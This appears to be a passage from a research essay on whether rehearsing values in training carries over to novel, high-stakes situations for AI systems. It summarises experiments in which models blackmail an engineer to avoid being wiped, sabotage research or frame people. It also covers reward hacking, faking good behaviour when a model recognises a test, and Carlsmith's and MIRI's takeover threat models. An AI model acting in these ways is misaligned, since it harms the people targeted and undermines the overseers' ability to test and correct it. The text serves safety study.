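Astra mostly scored higher with more effort on the standard setup, but effort made little difference on the adapted one. Remembering what it had already worked out about a game seems to have helped Astra more than thinking longer before each move.

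Astra's records show that it wrote down each game's objects and rules in a compact shorthand of its own, then used it to plan sequences of moves. In a separate test where it could also run code, it began a maze game by writing a program for finding routes. When guards appeared, it added a program for combat, then one for moving patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened. In effect, it built a world model after it arrived, corrected the model and used it to plan. On the adapted setup at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a system can handle a new situation without a specific plan made in advance.

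#### How much of this was practice?

A system without a specific plan may still have had a lot of preparation. Astra could form a hypothesis, test it and write a program because its training had taught it to. That training is closer to rehearsing a method, as Carlsmith recommends, than to not rehearsing at all.

Its training may also have included similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how practice can replace adaptation. A model invents tasks similar to the test's, solves them, checks the answers with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times can cover the possible tasks so densely that little in the real test is new. The foundation believes that this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the colours that the test assigns to numbers, although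 nobody had told it which colour each number stood for.

ARC-AGI-3's secret games make this harder, but developers had about six months between its launch and Astra's first result to produce similar games. Outsiders can't tell how much Astra's score depends on that kind of practice. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra's ability to build models of new games impressive but considers how robust it is the key open question.

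The ideal experiment would test one model on problems that differ from its training data by measured steps. Outsiders can't easily do this when they don't know what the training data contain. Some rougher comparisons suggest that skill can drop sharply between formats that look related. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on its second set of static puzzles and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. A smaller model from November, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. The setup explains some of the gap for GPT-5.6, but even three times 7.78% is far below 92.5%.

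The foundation also hired researchers to build supporting software for language models based on three of the public games, then tested it on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. The software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another. Because the model was the same in both, its general ability doesn't explain the difference. The airline pilots' varied practice also helped in some situations but not others. Astra's later scores show that a stronger model can do without such software, but they don't show how much relevant practice it needed first.

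### When thinking ahead still pays

ARC-AGI-3 presents unfamiliar situations under forgiving conditions. The game doesn't change while the player thinks, most mistakes are reversible, the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, and the game clearly shows when a level is complete. Thinking in advance is still valuable where conditions like these don't hold.

Thinking in advance helps most clearly when time is short. Lin and colleagues found that it helped most when the model had little opportunity to reason later. An AI system flying an aircraft with a failing engine may have only a few seconds to respond, so a model that needs two minutes to find the right answer would be too late. Practice can turn the result of slow reasoning into a fast response, as when MuZero's policy was trained to match the results of its search.

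Irreversible acts are another case, because reasoning can't supply information that the system doesn't have. Astra learned the rules of each game partly by trying things, but someone faced with Plaut's two buttons can't do that. Rehearsing in a simulator lets the system make mistakes where they do no harm, provided that the simulator predicts the relevant consequences correctly. But a plan based on a bad forecast can also do lasting damage, so the safest use of advance thought may be to decide which actions the system must not take until someone has checked them.

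Thinking ahead also helps when many copies of a system have to act alike. A family that agrees in advance where to meet after a fire can find each other even if the spot isn't the best one. Suppose each copy of an AI system, reasoning separately, has a 95% chance of choosing a particular acceptable response. If their choices are independent, the chance that ten copies all choose it is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. For a hundred copies, it is below 1%. Real copies share their training, so their choices will be more alike than this, but they also have different conversations, which can lead them to choose differently. A policy settled in advance removes that source of disagreement, and people can inspect it before anyone depends on it.

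Finally, the situation may distort judgement. In Herd's first scenario, the user spends the conversation building a case for copying the model's weights, whereas nobody tries to persuade the player in the ARC-AGI-3 games. More reasoning at that moment might help the model find the flaw in the user's case, or it might help the model justify giving in. Skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee the first outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what its user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

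Fixing a decision in advance protects it from persuasion, much as a smoker can guard against a craving by giving away the cigarettes before it starts. But it also keeps the system from responding to honest people with new information. If the user is right that leaving the weights in place will cause a disaster, a fixed refusal does harm. Deciding in advance is therefore most attractive when justified exceptions are rare, or when the system can pause and let somebody outside the conversation check the claim.

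## Whether rehearsed values carry over to new situations

A decision made in advance protects a system only if it holds under kinds of pressure that nobody rehearsed. Experiments on language models test this more directly than the evidence on pilots or rats does, because researchers can train copies of one model on different material, expose every copy to the same temptation and count how often each one gives in.

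### Tests in which misbehaviour pays

Many of these experiments use the agentic misalignment tests, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. In a typical test, a language model handles email for a fictional organisation and has instructions to serve American interests. The emails reveal that someone called Kyle is about to wipe the model, with leadership's approval, and that he is having an affair. The model can send emails, so it could blackmail Kyle, though nobody suggests this. In other versions, it has a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

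Models from several developers sometimes chose the harmful act. One that resorted to blackmail reasoned that using the affair was "an ethical gray area", but that being shut down would end its ability to pursue its goal. The tests are demanding because the model has to notice the temptation unprompted, and resisting it means accepting replacement. They also differ from the training that should have prepared the model. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with.

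Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the failures mainly to that gap. They think a model in a situation its safety training didn't cover falls back on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. It then treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories tend to go. In one experiment that supports this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much less often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. Some of its good conduct therefore depended on a detail that should not matter, the kind Herd wants developers to vary in training.

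### Refusals with and without reasons

Rehearsing situations like those in the test, the most direct version of what Herd proposes, achieved little in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which an assistant with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 selected transcripts in which the assistant declined to do so. Averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing, misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed the right choice in a nearly identical situation.

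The researchers then improved the answers by giving the assistant extra instructions as it wrote them. These told it to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant still declined to misbehave, but it spent more of each answer working through its obligations. The researchers deleted the extra instructions before training the model on these answers. The training cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

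| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals in near-copies of the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning, in near-copies | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More refusals with fuller reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

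In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defences affect without human approval. The model declines to name a figure, recommends involving operations staff, senior leaders and perhaps regulators, and suggests ways to make human approval faster. Nobody threatens to replace the model, and it has nothing to gain. Yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice improved results on the blackmail and sabotage tests as much as training on about 85 million tokens of near-copies of those tests. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

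The broader assessment matters because a model trained on near-copies of a test may only have learned to recognise the test. Anthropic's released models suggest this can happen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

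Variety helped even when it was irrelevant to the task. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added more varied background instructions and descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary safety conversations, without changing the user's request. The model then improved slightly faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

#### What the comparisons leave open

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, and some of their checks support this. When they repeated part of the comparison with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, the results were similar, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. They also tried skipping the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Misbehaviour was then 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

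But the better answers differed from the plain ones in the values they expressed as well as in their reasons. The extra instructions told the assistant what to value as well as to think carefully, so its answers also expressed more openness and more deference to humans. Rewriting the advice also changed its content, style and explanations at once. An experiment that kept the values the same and varied only the explanations would show how much the explanations contribute.

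The advice was also closer to the tests than it looks. To generate it, the researchers described the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action for the model's own interests, and had Claude list relevant principles from its constitution. The conversations therefore dealt with the same weakness as the tests, though they looked nothing like them, just as the story about monsters and globes shares the structure of the Tower of Hanoi. The results are good evidence that a value can carry over from advising to acting, but weaker evidence about kinds of misconduct that the researchers didn't have in mind when they prepared the training.

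### Reading about good conduct

Developers can also teach a model values through synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training it on generated texts, such as essays or stories, instead of on example conversations. They often do this during midtraining, a stage after general pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant.

Kutasov and colleagues generated documents discussing Claude's constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A model trained on a large collection of these, with an emphasis on the stories, resorted to blackmail 19% of the time, compared with 65% without them. The stories did not target blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Some narrated the AI character's thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues believe these signs of good mental health help, but acknowledge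 that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

They also converted the documents into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant gives the same information. The models learned the constitution less well from these conversations, possibly because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents and so treat a document as a source of facts. A conversation in which the assistant confidently gives unfamiliar information might instead teach a model that assistants make things up.

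#### One set of examples, two lessons

Reading may help because a model learns from it what its later examples are meant to teach. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small model on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things or for American ones. Before the conversations, one copy read documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other read documents that attributed them to pro-American values.

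The first copy later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Because the conversations were identical, the documents must have caused the difference. Examples often fit several rules, as Plaut's coffee robot shows, and an explanation can determine which rule a learner takes from them.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment. They wrote a specification (a document describing how a model should behave) about self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on documents about this specification, then on simple conversations that followed it.

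| Training | Misbehaviour of Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Reading the documents helped less when the models had many more conversations to learn from. With enough examples of written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, although both versions misbehaved so rarely by then that any difference between them would have been hard to measure. Reading may therefore reduce the number of conversations a model needs without teaching it anything it couldn't learn from conversations alone.

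Li and colleagues used the same method to compare two ways of expanding a set of five rules, either explaining the values behind each rule or adding more detailed subrules. Both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. That supports Carlsmith's suggestion that a system should practise extending principles and not just memorise verdicts. But the specification and the tests were both about self-preservation, so, as with the advice conversations, the models faced new situations on a familiar subject.

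### Rewarding good conduct

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own answers, rather than having it read about or imitate somebody else's behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested how far the effects of such rewards spread. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering. In these conversations, they rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training, all of the usual kind.

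The model trained on traits scored higher on 44 of 53 separate tests of deception, cheating, safety and related behaviour, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Of the statistically significant changes, 30 were improvements and three were declines.

A stricter experiment trained a model only on conversations about health. In an example of such a conversation, a user asks about a study of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the assistant cited earlier, and the assistant should admit that it can't verify the study. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One test uses impossible programming tasks, which a model can appear to complete only by cheating. The score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%, so the model cheated less but still often.

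To isolate the effect of the rewards, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same varied conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of good traits. It did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. Encountering moral dilemmas in training was therefore not enough to produce the improvement.

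The model may have improved partly by becoming more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, compared with the comparison model's 1.5%. Refusals can't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

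The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked separately at 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The smaller gain could mean that some of the overall improvement was specific to artificial tests, although the two sets of tests also differ in other ways.

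Honesty about medical evidence and honesty about computer code may depend on one underlying tendency, just as the airline pilots' varied practice and their main test depended on the same principles. Jagadeesh and colleagues' central hypothesis is that such a shared tendency exists. If they are right, rehearsal is more promising, because developers can't list every situation but may be able to train a few traits that matter in most of them.

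### Where the gains stop

Simpler tests had already supported the idea that models learn how to behave from what they read about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several small models from scratch and varied what the models read about AI. They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. When about 1% of the training text consisted of generated documents about AIs making good choices, the share of harmful choices fell from 45% to 9% on scenarios that matched the documents, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios that had no matching documents. Documents about AIs making bad choices raised the share to 51% on matching scenarios but had no effect on the others.

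Choosing between two options on a list is much easier than noticing a temptation in the middle of a job. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a larger model on some of the same documents and testing it in more realistic ways. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training.

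| Type of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice scenarios like those in the documents | Documents about good AIs gave the best results, and documents about bad AIs gave the worst |
| Realistic conversations | Both kinds of documents gave results as good as or better than no documents, and usually similar to each other |
| Tasks in which the model acts as an agent | No significant difference on average |

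Documents about well-behaved AIs clearly helped on tests that resembled the documents, but not on tests where the model had to act. Surprisingly, in conversations, documents about misbehaving AIs mostly helped as much as documents about well-behaved ones. On a test of concern for human well-being, the documents about misbehaving AIs helped more. The main exception was a blackmail scenario, where the documents about well-behaved AIs worked better.

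OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, which would help regardless of how the AIs in the documents behave. That would undermine the idea that models simply imitate the AIs they read about. Some of the fall in blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues found might also have come from reading about AI ethics in any form, since their comparison model read no such documents. A comparison with stories about badly behaved AIs would help to settle this. The cheese experiment doesn't have the same problem, because both copies of the model read documents.

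OpenAI's experiment, however, was only a partial test of reading. It used only one kind of document, mostly accounts of AIs choosing between a good and a bad action, and didn't explain a particular model's values. It also left out the later conversations in which those values are put into practice. Li and colleagues got their best results by combining documents with such conversations, so the two studies are compatible.

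#### Starting earlier

Midtraining may also come too late to change deep-seated values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments about values to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another only at the end. They then tested both models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether to report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug.

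The model that had read the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one that had read them only at the end. On this measure, late reading did no better than no reading, although it did make models more resistant to being tricked into giving harmful answers. Early reading reduced risky choices only if the later assistant training used answers in a matching style. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and Minder and colleagues recorded which option each model assigned a higher probability, not what it did when it could act.

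#### Rules without examples

Developers particularly want an AI's values to cover cases that developers have no examples of. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created a fictional world to test whether reading can achieve this. An AI dispatcher in this world assigns crews to trading voyages, and it can either follow a charter that distributes the work fairly and never mentions price, or choose the cheapest crew.

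The models read about all seven clauses of the charter, then practised on examples that required only five. They learned those five perfectly, as did models that had never read about the charter. On the other two clauses, reading about the charter raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without giving worked examples. In a second experiment with an invented programming language, practice on four of its rules made models less likely to follow four others they had only read about. Reading about a rule therefore helps, but a model that still breaks the rule about half the time is not ready for situations where breaking it would be serious.

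### When later training pulls the other way

The effects of preparation also have to last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents persisted through further reinforcement learning. But this training rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later lessons conflict with earlier ones. Models first read about the charter, then practised on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices later differed, the largest model made the fair one 90% of the time, which agrees with the cheese experiment. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. After this training, the model made the fair choice only 13% of the time. When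 2% of the examples instead favoured the charter, a model that had read about maximising profit made the profitable choice 46% of the time, down from 92%.

A simple calculation suggests why so few examples can matter so much. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so they give no reason to prefer either. Suppose the documents have convinced a learner that the charter is a million times more likely than profit to be the dispatcher's motive. Suppose also that each conflicting example is twice as likely if the motive is profit. After *n* conflicting examples, the odds in favour of the charter are

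1,000,000 / 2<sup>*n*</sup>,

which falls below 1 after just 20 examples. Language models don't compute odds like this, but they too can learn which motive is right only from examples that distinguish the two. In the experiment, all of those examples pointed to profit. The model arguably learned exactly what its examples taught. The danger is that real training may also contain a few misleading examples or rewards that developers haven't noticed.

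#### Learning to cheat

In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this can also start to behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers can often prevent this spread by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learns to cheat, but its behaviour elsewhere stays much the same.

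In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether reading could provide the same protection in advance. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The documents seemed to work, as the model expressed this view when questioned, applied it to related topics, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably than before.

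The researchers then gave the model programming problems with faulty tests, so that cheating earned rewards, and afterwards looked for other kinds of misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human colleague breaks the rules, and it can fabricate a violation. Models that had learned to cheat received overall misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 without the documents, and worse scores, between 0.37 and 0.55, with them. Models told during training that cheating was acceptable scored about as well as models that never learned to cheat.

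In this case, preparation did harm, and it also made the model learn to cheat sooner. Part of the higher score comes from a blackmail test on which the model already did worse after reading the documents, before it had learned to cheat. The difference between the groups was still significant without that test.

In a second experiment, documents influenced later learning. Jose and Stastny had a model read that reward hackers tend to be consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results. When that model learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions became more consequentialist. This did not happen to a model that learned to cheat without reading the documents. They propose that documents can create a new association, such as one between cheating and a moral theory, more easily than break an old one, such as that between cheating and being bad. The cheese experiment also involved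 a new association. Tice and colleagues likewise found that reading about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment.

*Shallow Beliefs* covers one model and one set of programming tasks, and companies may use far more documents than Jose and Stastny did. Rewards might also instil values more firmly than training on documents does. When Jagadeesh and colleagues later trained their model to give bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the smaller drop may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewards for good traits.

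### What models say and what they do

Someone who only interviewed the model in *Shallow Beliefs* or the dispatcher models would have concluded that the preparation had succeeded. The dispatcher model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time described and endorsed it about equally often in conversation. In another version of the dispatcher experiment, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

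Even rewording a question can show that a model has learned a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on text about the constitution, and the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same difference.

What models say about their values can still be informative about how they act. Across many versions of their model, Kutasov and colleagues found that those that knew the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and resorted to blackmail less. But these versions had been trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved their statements and their conduct separately. Also, none of them had later training that rewarded the opposite behaviour. In the experiments with dispatchers and cheating,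 that kind of training caused models to act differently from what they said.

People show a similar gap, as did the women who expected to challenge a harassing interviewer. So developers also need to examine what models actually do, including acts nobody approved. In October 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an investigation into why a model called Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that other people's systems rely on.

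## How far the analogy reaches AI systems facing transformative change

The case for preparing AI systems the way people prepare themselves is an argument by analogy. Such an argument concludes that something true of a familiar source case is also true of a target case that resembles it. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound resembled morphine in structure and made the tails of mice curl in a way that only morphine had done before. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and it did. Schaumann's argument was stronger than Reid's, even though it relied on fewer similarities.

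### What makes an analogy strong

Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), which also describes the philosopher Mary Hesse's 1966 approach to the problem. Hesse separated horizontal relations, which are similarities between the two cases, from vertical relations, which connect features within one case. Earth and Mars both have moons, which is a horizontal relation. A connection between having a moon and supporting life would be a vertical relation, and Reid had no evidence of one. For Hesse, an acceptable analogy needs observable similarities, a causal connection in the source case between the shared features and the result, and no known difference in the features essential to that connection.

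These conditions are a little too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points. The prediction was reasonable, although nobody knew of a causal connection between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, therefore proposes two looser conditions. The source must show a clear connection, causal or not, between the shared features and the result. The target must also have no critical disanalogy, which is a known difference that would break this connection. According to *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, Bartha thinks Hesse's theory relies too heavily on horizontal relations, though his own criteria are qualitative.

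A difference can also make an analogy stronger. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But cold hinders life, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

Even a good analogy may show only that an idea deserves a test. Franklin ended the list of similarities by calling for an experiment.

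### What the human and animal evidence can lend

Among the evidence on people and animals, the clearest link between preparation and success comes from the airline pilots who practised unpredictable failures. Because the details of the failures kept changing, the pilots had to learn the underlying principle. This explanation doesn't depend on the pilots being human, and varied simulations seem to help robots for the same reason, so the analogy is strong by Bartha's conditions.

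The pilot evidence supports only a limited conclusion, though. The same pilots had no clear advantage when the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem that involved a different principle. They didn't show a general ability to handle novelty, so the analogy gives no reason to expect one in AI systems. The animal evidence supports even less, because researchers have found activity in rats' brains that matches untried routes but have hardly tested whether it helps the rats in unfamiliar places.

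The studies of pilots and animals provide no evidence on whether rehearsing values helps preserve them. Flight instructors assume that pilots want to land safely, and none of the experiments tested whether drills keep anyone's aims good. Rehearsed values may still hold up in AI systems, but the evidence has to come from AI systems themselves.

### Differences between human and AI rehearsal

A pilot is much the same person months after practising, but developers may retrain or enlarge an AI system in that time. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who seems extremely nice and gets a chance to kill somebody and steal their money. That person's behaviour is harder to predict if they first take a new drug that raises intelligence, because the drug might change more than intelligence. Such changes weaken the analogy for skills and more seriously for values, since a few contrary examples in later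 training can reverse a preference that a model learned earlier. Developers can partly make up for this by repeating rehearsals after every change, as airlines do with their pilots. Carlsmith also recommends raising a system's capability only while it has no dangerous options, and testing the stronger version thoroughly before it gets any.

Training on scenarios can also change a model's motives, whereas a drill mostly leaves a person's motives alone. For values, this difference is critical, because the human evidence assumes that motives stay fixed. Herd's proposal relies on training to change motives, but the change can be harmful. Documents that excused reward hacking left a model more badly behaved after it learned to cheat. However, training on ethical advice made a model much less willing to blackmail people, so the difference isn't in itself a reason for pessimism.

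Pilots know when they are in a simulator, and an AI system may know when it is in a rehearsal. For pilots, knowing this mainly removes the surprise. They have no reason to hide what they would do in a real aircraft, because they and their instructors both want it to land safely. A model may behave well in a rehearsal because it has learned to be cautious in situations that resemble tests, or because it wants its developers to trust it with more power. In both cases, the rehearsal gives developers too favourable a picture of how the model would behave in a real situation. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 rehearsals but recognises 99% of them as rehearsals. Its developers then have only about ten responses that show what it does when it believes the situation is real, and they don't know which responses those are.

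Developers might try to make rehearsals more convincing, for example with what Carlsmith calls a "fake rogue option", a staged chance to defy humans that the system takes to be real. A capable system may recognise that the scenario is staged, particularly if it depends on great technological progress, since inventing a believable new technology is harder than spotting a false one. If researchers understood a model's internal workings well enough, they could instead directly alter what it believes about its situation. They could also add noise to its internal activity, which might disrupt its attempts to hide something. Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on any of this. Training a model whenever a test catches it scheming may also teach it to hide better, so Carlsmith distinguishes tests that developers train on from tests they use only to check the result. Because a system may recognise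 a rehearsal, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real situation. This matters more for values than for skills, because a system can pretend to be honest more easily than it can pretend to solve a problem.

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If each of 1,000 pilots has an independent 1% chance of responding wrongly to an emergency, about ten of them will. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that training has given a model the wrong response, and 1,000 copies face the emergency. Most likely none of them fails, but there is a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, so the average benefit of rehearsal is the same. But the copies lack a safeguard that makes imperfect training tolerable in people, because a person's colleague may notice the error. Carlsmith hopes that if some copies go rogue on especially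 odd inputs, developers can use the many others to deal with the problem. That would work for failures that depend on one copy's situation, but not for a flaw that appears in every copy at once.

Two other differences favour AI systems. A pilot gets a limited number of practice runs, but a model can go through millions of scenarios. Developers can also learn far more from the results. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics limits what researchers may do to them. With a model, researchers can search a huge range of harmless situations for bad behaviour, then change one detail at a time to find its cause. Carlsmith imagines a button that displays a summary of a model's behaviour after every change to its training. The moral status of AI systems might also limit such experiments, however. Scale strengthens the analogy only for the features that the scenarios vary.

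AI systems also don't panic as pilots do. Startle hinders pilots much as cold hinders microbes, so a prepared system that doesn't startle should be more likely to use what it has learned. But people drill partly so that they can respond automatically before panic interferes, and a system that never panics gains nothing from that part of a drill. The absence of panic is therefore a reason to expect AI systems to handle emergencies better than people, but not a reason to attribute that advantage to rehearsal.

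### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

Developers have to infer how an AI system will behave in the real event from how it behaves in rehearsal, whether or not the analogy with people holds. Carlsmith gives the most detailed account of why this is hard. In his account, a system goes rogue when it seeks power against human wishes, for example by resisting shutdown or taking over the world. An input is dangerous if going rogue on it could succeed, and safe if it couldn't. Developers can train and test a system on safe inputs, but testing it on a dangerous one risks the outcome they want to avoid. If the system takes control, they can't correct the mistake and try again. Yudkowsky and others call the first situation where this could happen the first critical try.

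Carlsmith divides the task into four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking, which would mean behaving well there in order to mislead its developers about what it will do elsewhere.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over from some safe inputs to others, until there is good reason to trust it on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.
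4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue on those inputs.

Carlsmith considers the fourth step comparatively easy because most reasonable instructions already forbid sabotage or a takeover. He thinks the second is the hardest, since a capable schemer would behave just like a trustworthy system on every safe input, and watching its behaviour may therefore never expose it.

The third step is difficult even for a system that isn't hiding anything. A real chance of gaining power makes it more tempting, much as power corrupts people. New options may expose a weakness that never mattered before, and new knowledge may change how the system understands its own concepts. Its behavior may also change for reasons nobody has thought of. Carlsmith also points out that some safe inputs are unavailable. Nobody can yet show a system a world in which someone really has cured cancer, or test how it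 would behave with far greater intelligence. Safe inputs also become scarce as systems become more capable, because an extremely skilled manipulator has dangerous options in almost any long conversation.

People can sometimes get something right the first time. They trust friends who have never had the chance to kill them, and the moon landing worked. In Carlsmith's most useful example, a model can press a button to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Its developers want to train it not to press the button, but they can't train it in conversations with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To find out whether the training will carry over to Dolphins fans, they can also leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of the training, then test the model on each of those groups. If it never presses the button in these tests, and its behavior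 isn't deceptive, there is little reason to expect it to press the button with Dolphins fans.

The example works because developers can practise on gaps of the same kind as the one they care about. A real chance to seize power may be a different kind of gap, and Carlsmith isn't sure any method can rule that out in advance. But developers may be able to make the gap smaller. Suppose a system does the same kind of work every day and humans check a random 1% of it. The other 99% may give it dangerous options, but if the system can't tell which work will be checked, the dangerous inputs look the same to it as the ones it trains on. Developers also don't have to get all the way to superintelligence with a single system. Each generation has to behave well enough to help make the next one safe, though each new set of dangerous inputs is also a new first try.

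### The argument that training will fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the gap is too wide. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the central claim of their book as the prediction that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, sets out their argument in three premises:

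1. Current methods produce AI systems driven by a tangle of strange, alien motives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. The world that such systems want most would be almost worthless to humans.
3. Superintelligent systems could take over the world and turn it into what they want most.

Together, the premises imply that superintelligence built with current methods would leave humans with nothing they value. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

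Soares pointed to human evolution when asked why helpful chatbots shouldn't reassure us, and MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same comparison. Natural selection favoured whatever helped genes to spread, but it gave humans a taste for sweet and fatty food rather than a desire to spread their genes. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give AI systems similar substitutes for the goals their developers intended, and expects these substitutes to fail as the systems become more intelligent. Because many of the problems appear only in systems powerful enough to be dangerous, developers would have to solve them on the first critical try. On this view, successful rehearsals are weak evidence of how a system will behave in unfamiliar conditions, since a taste for sweetness would have passed any test in the environment where it evolved.

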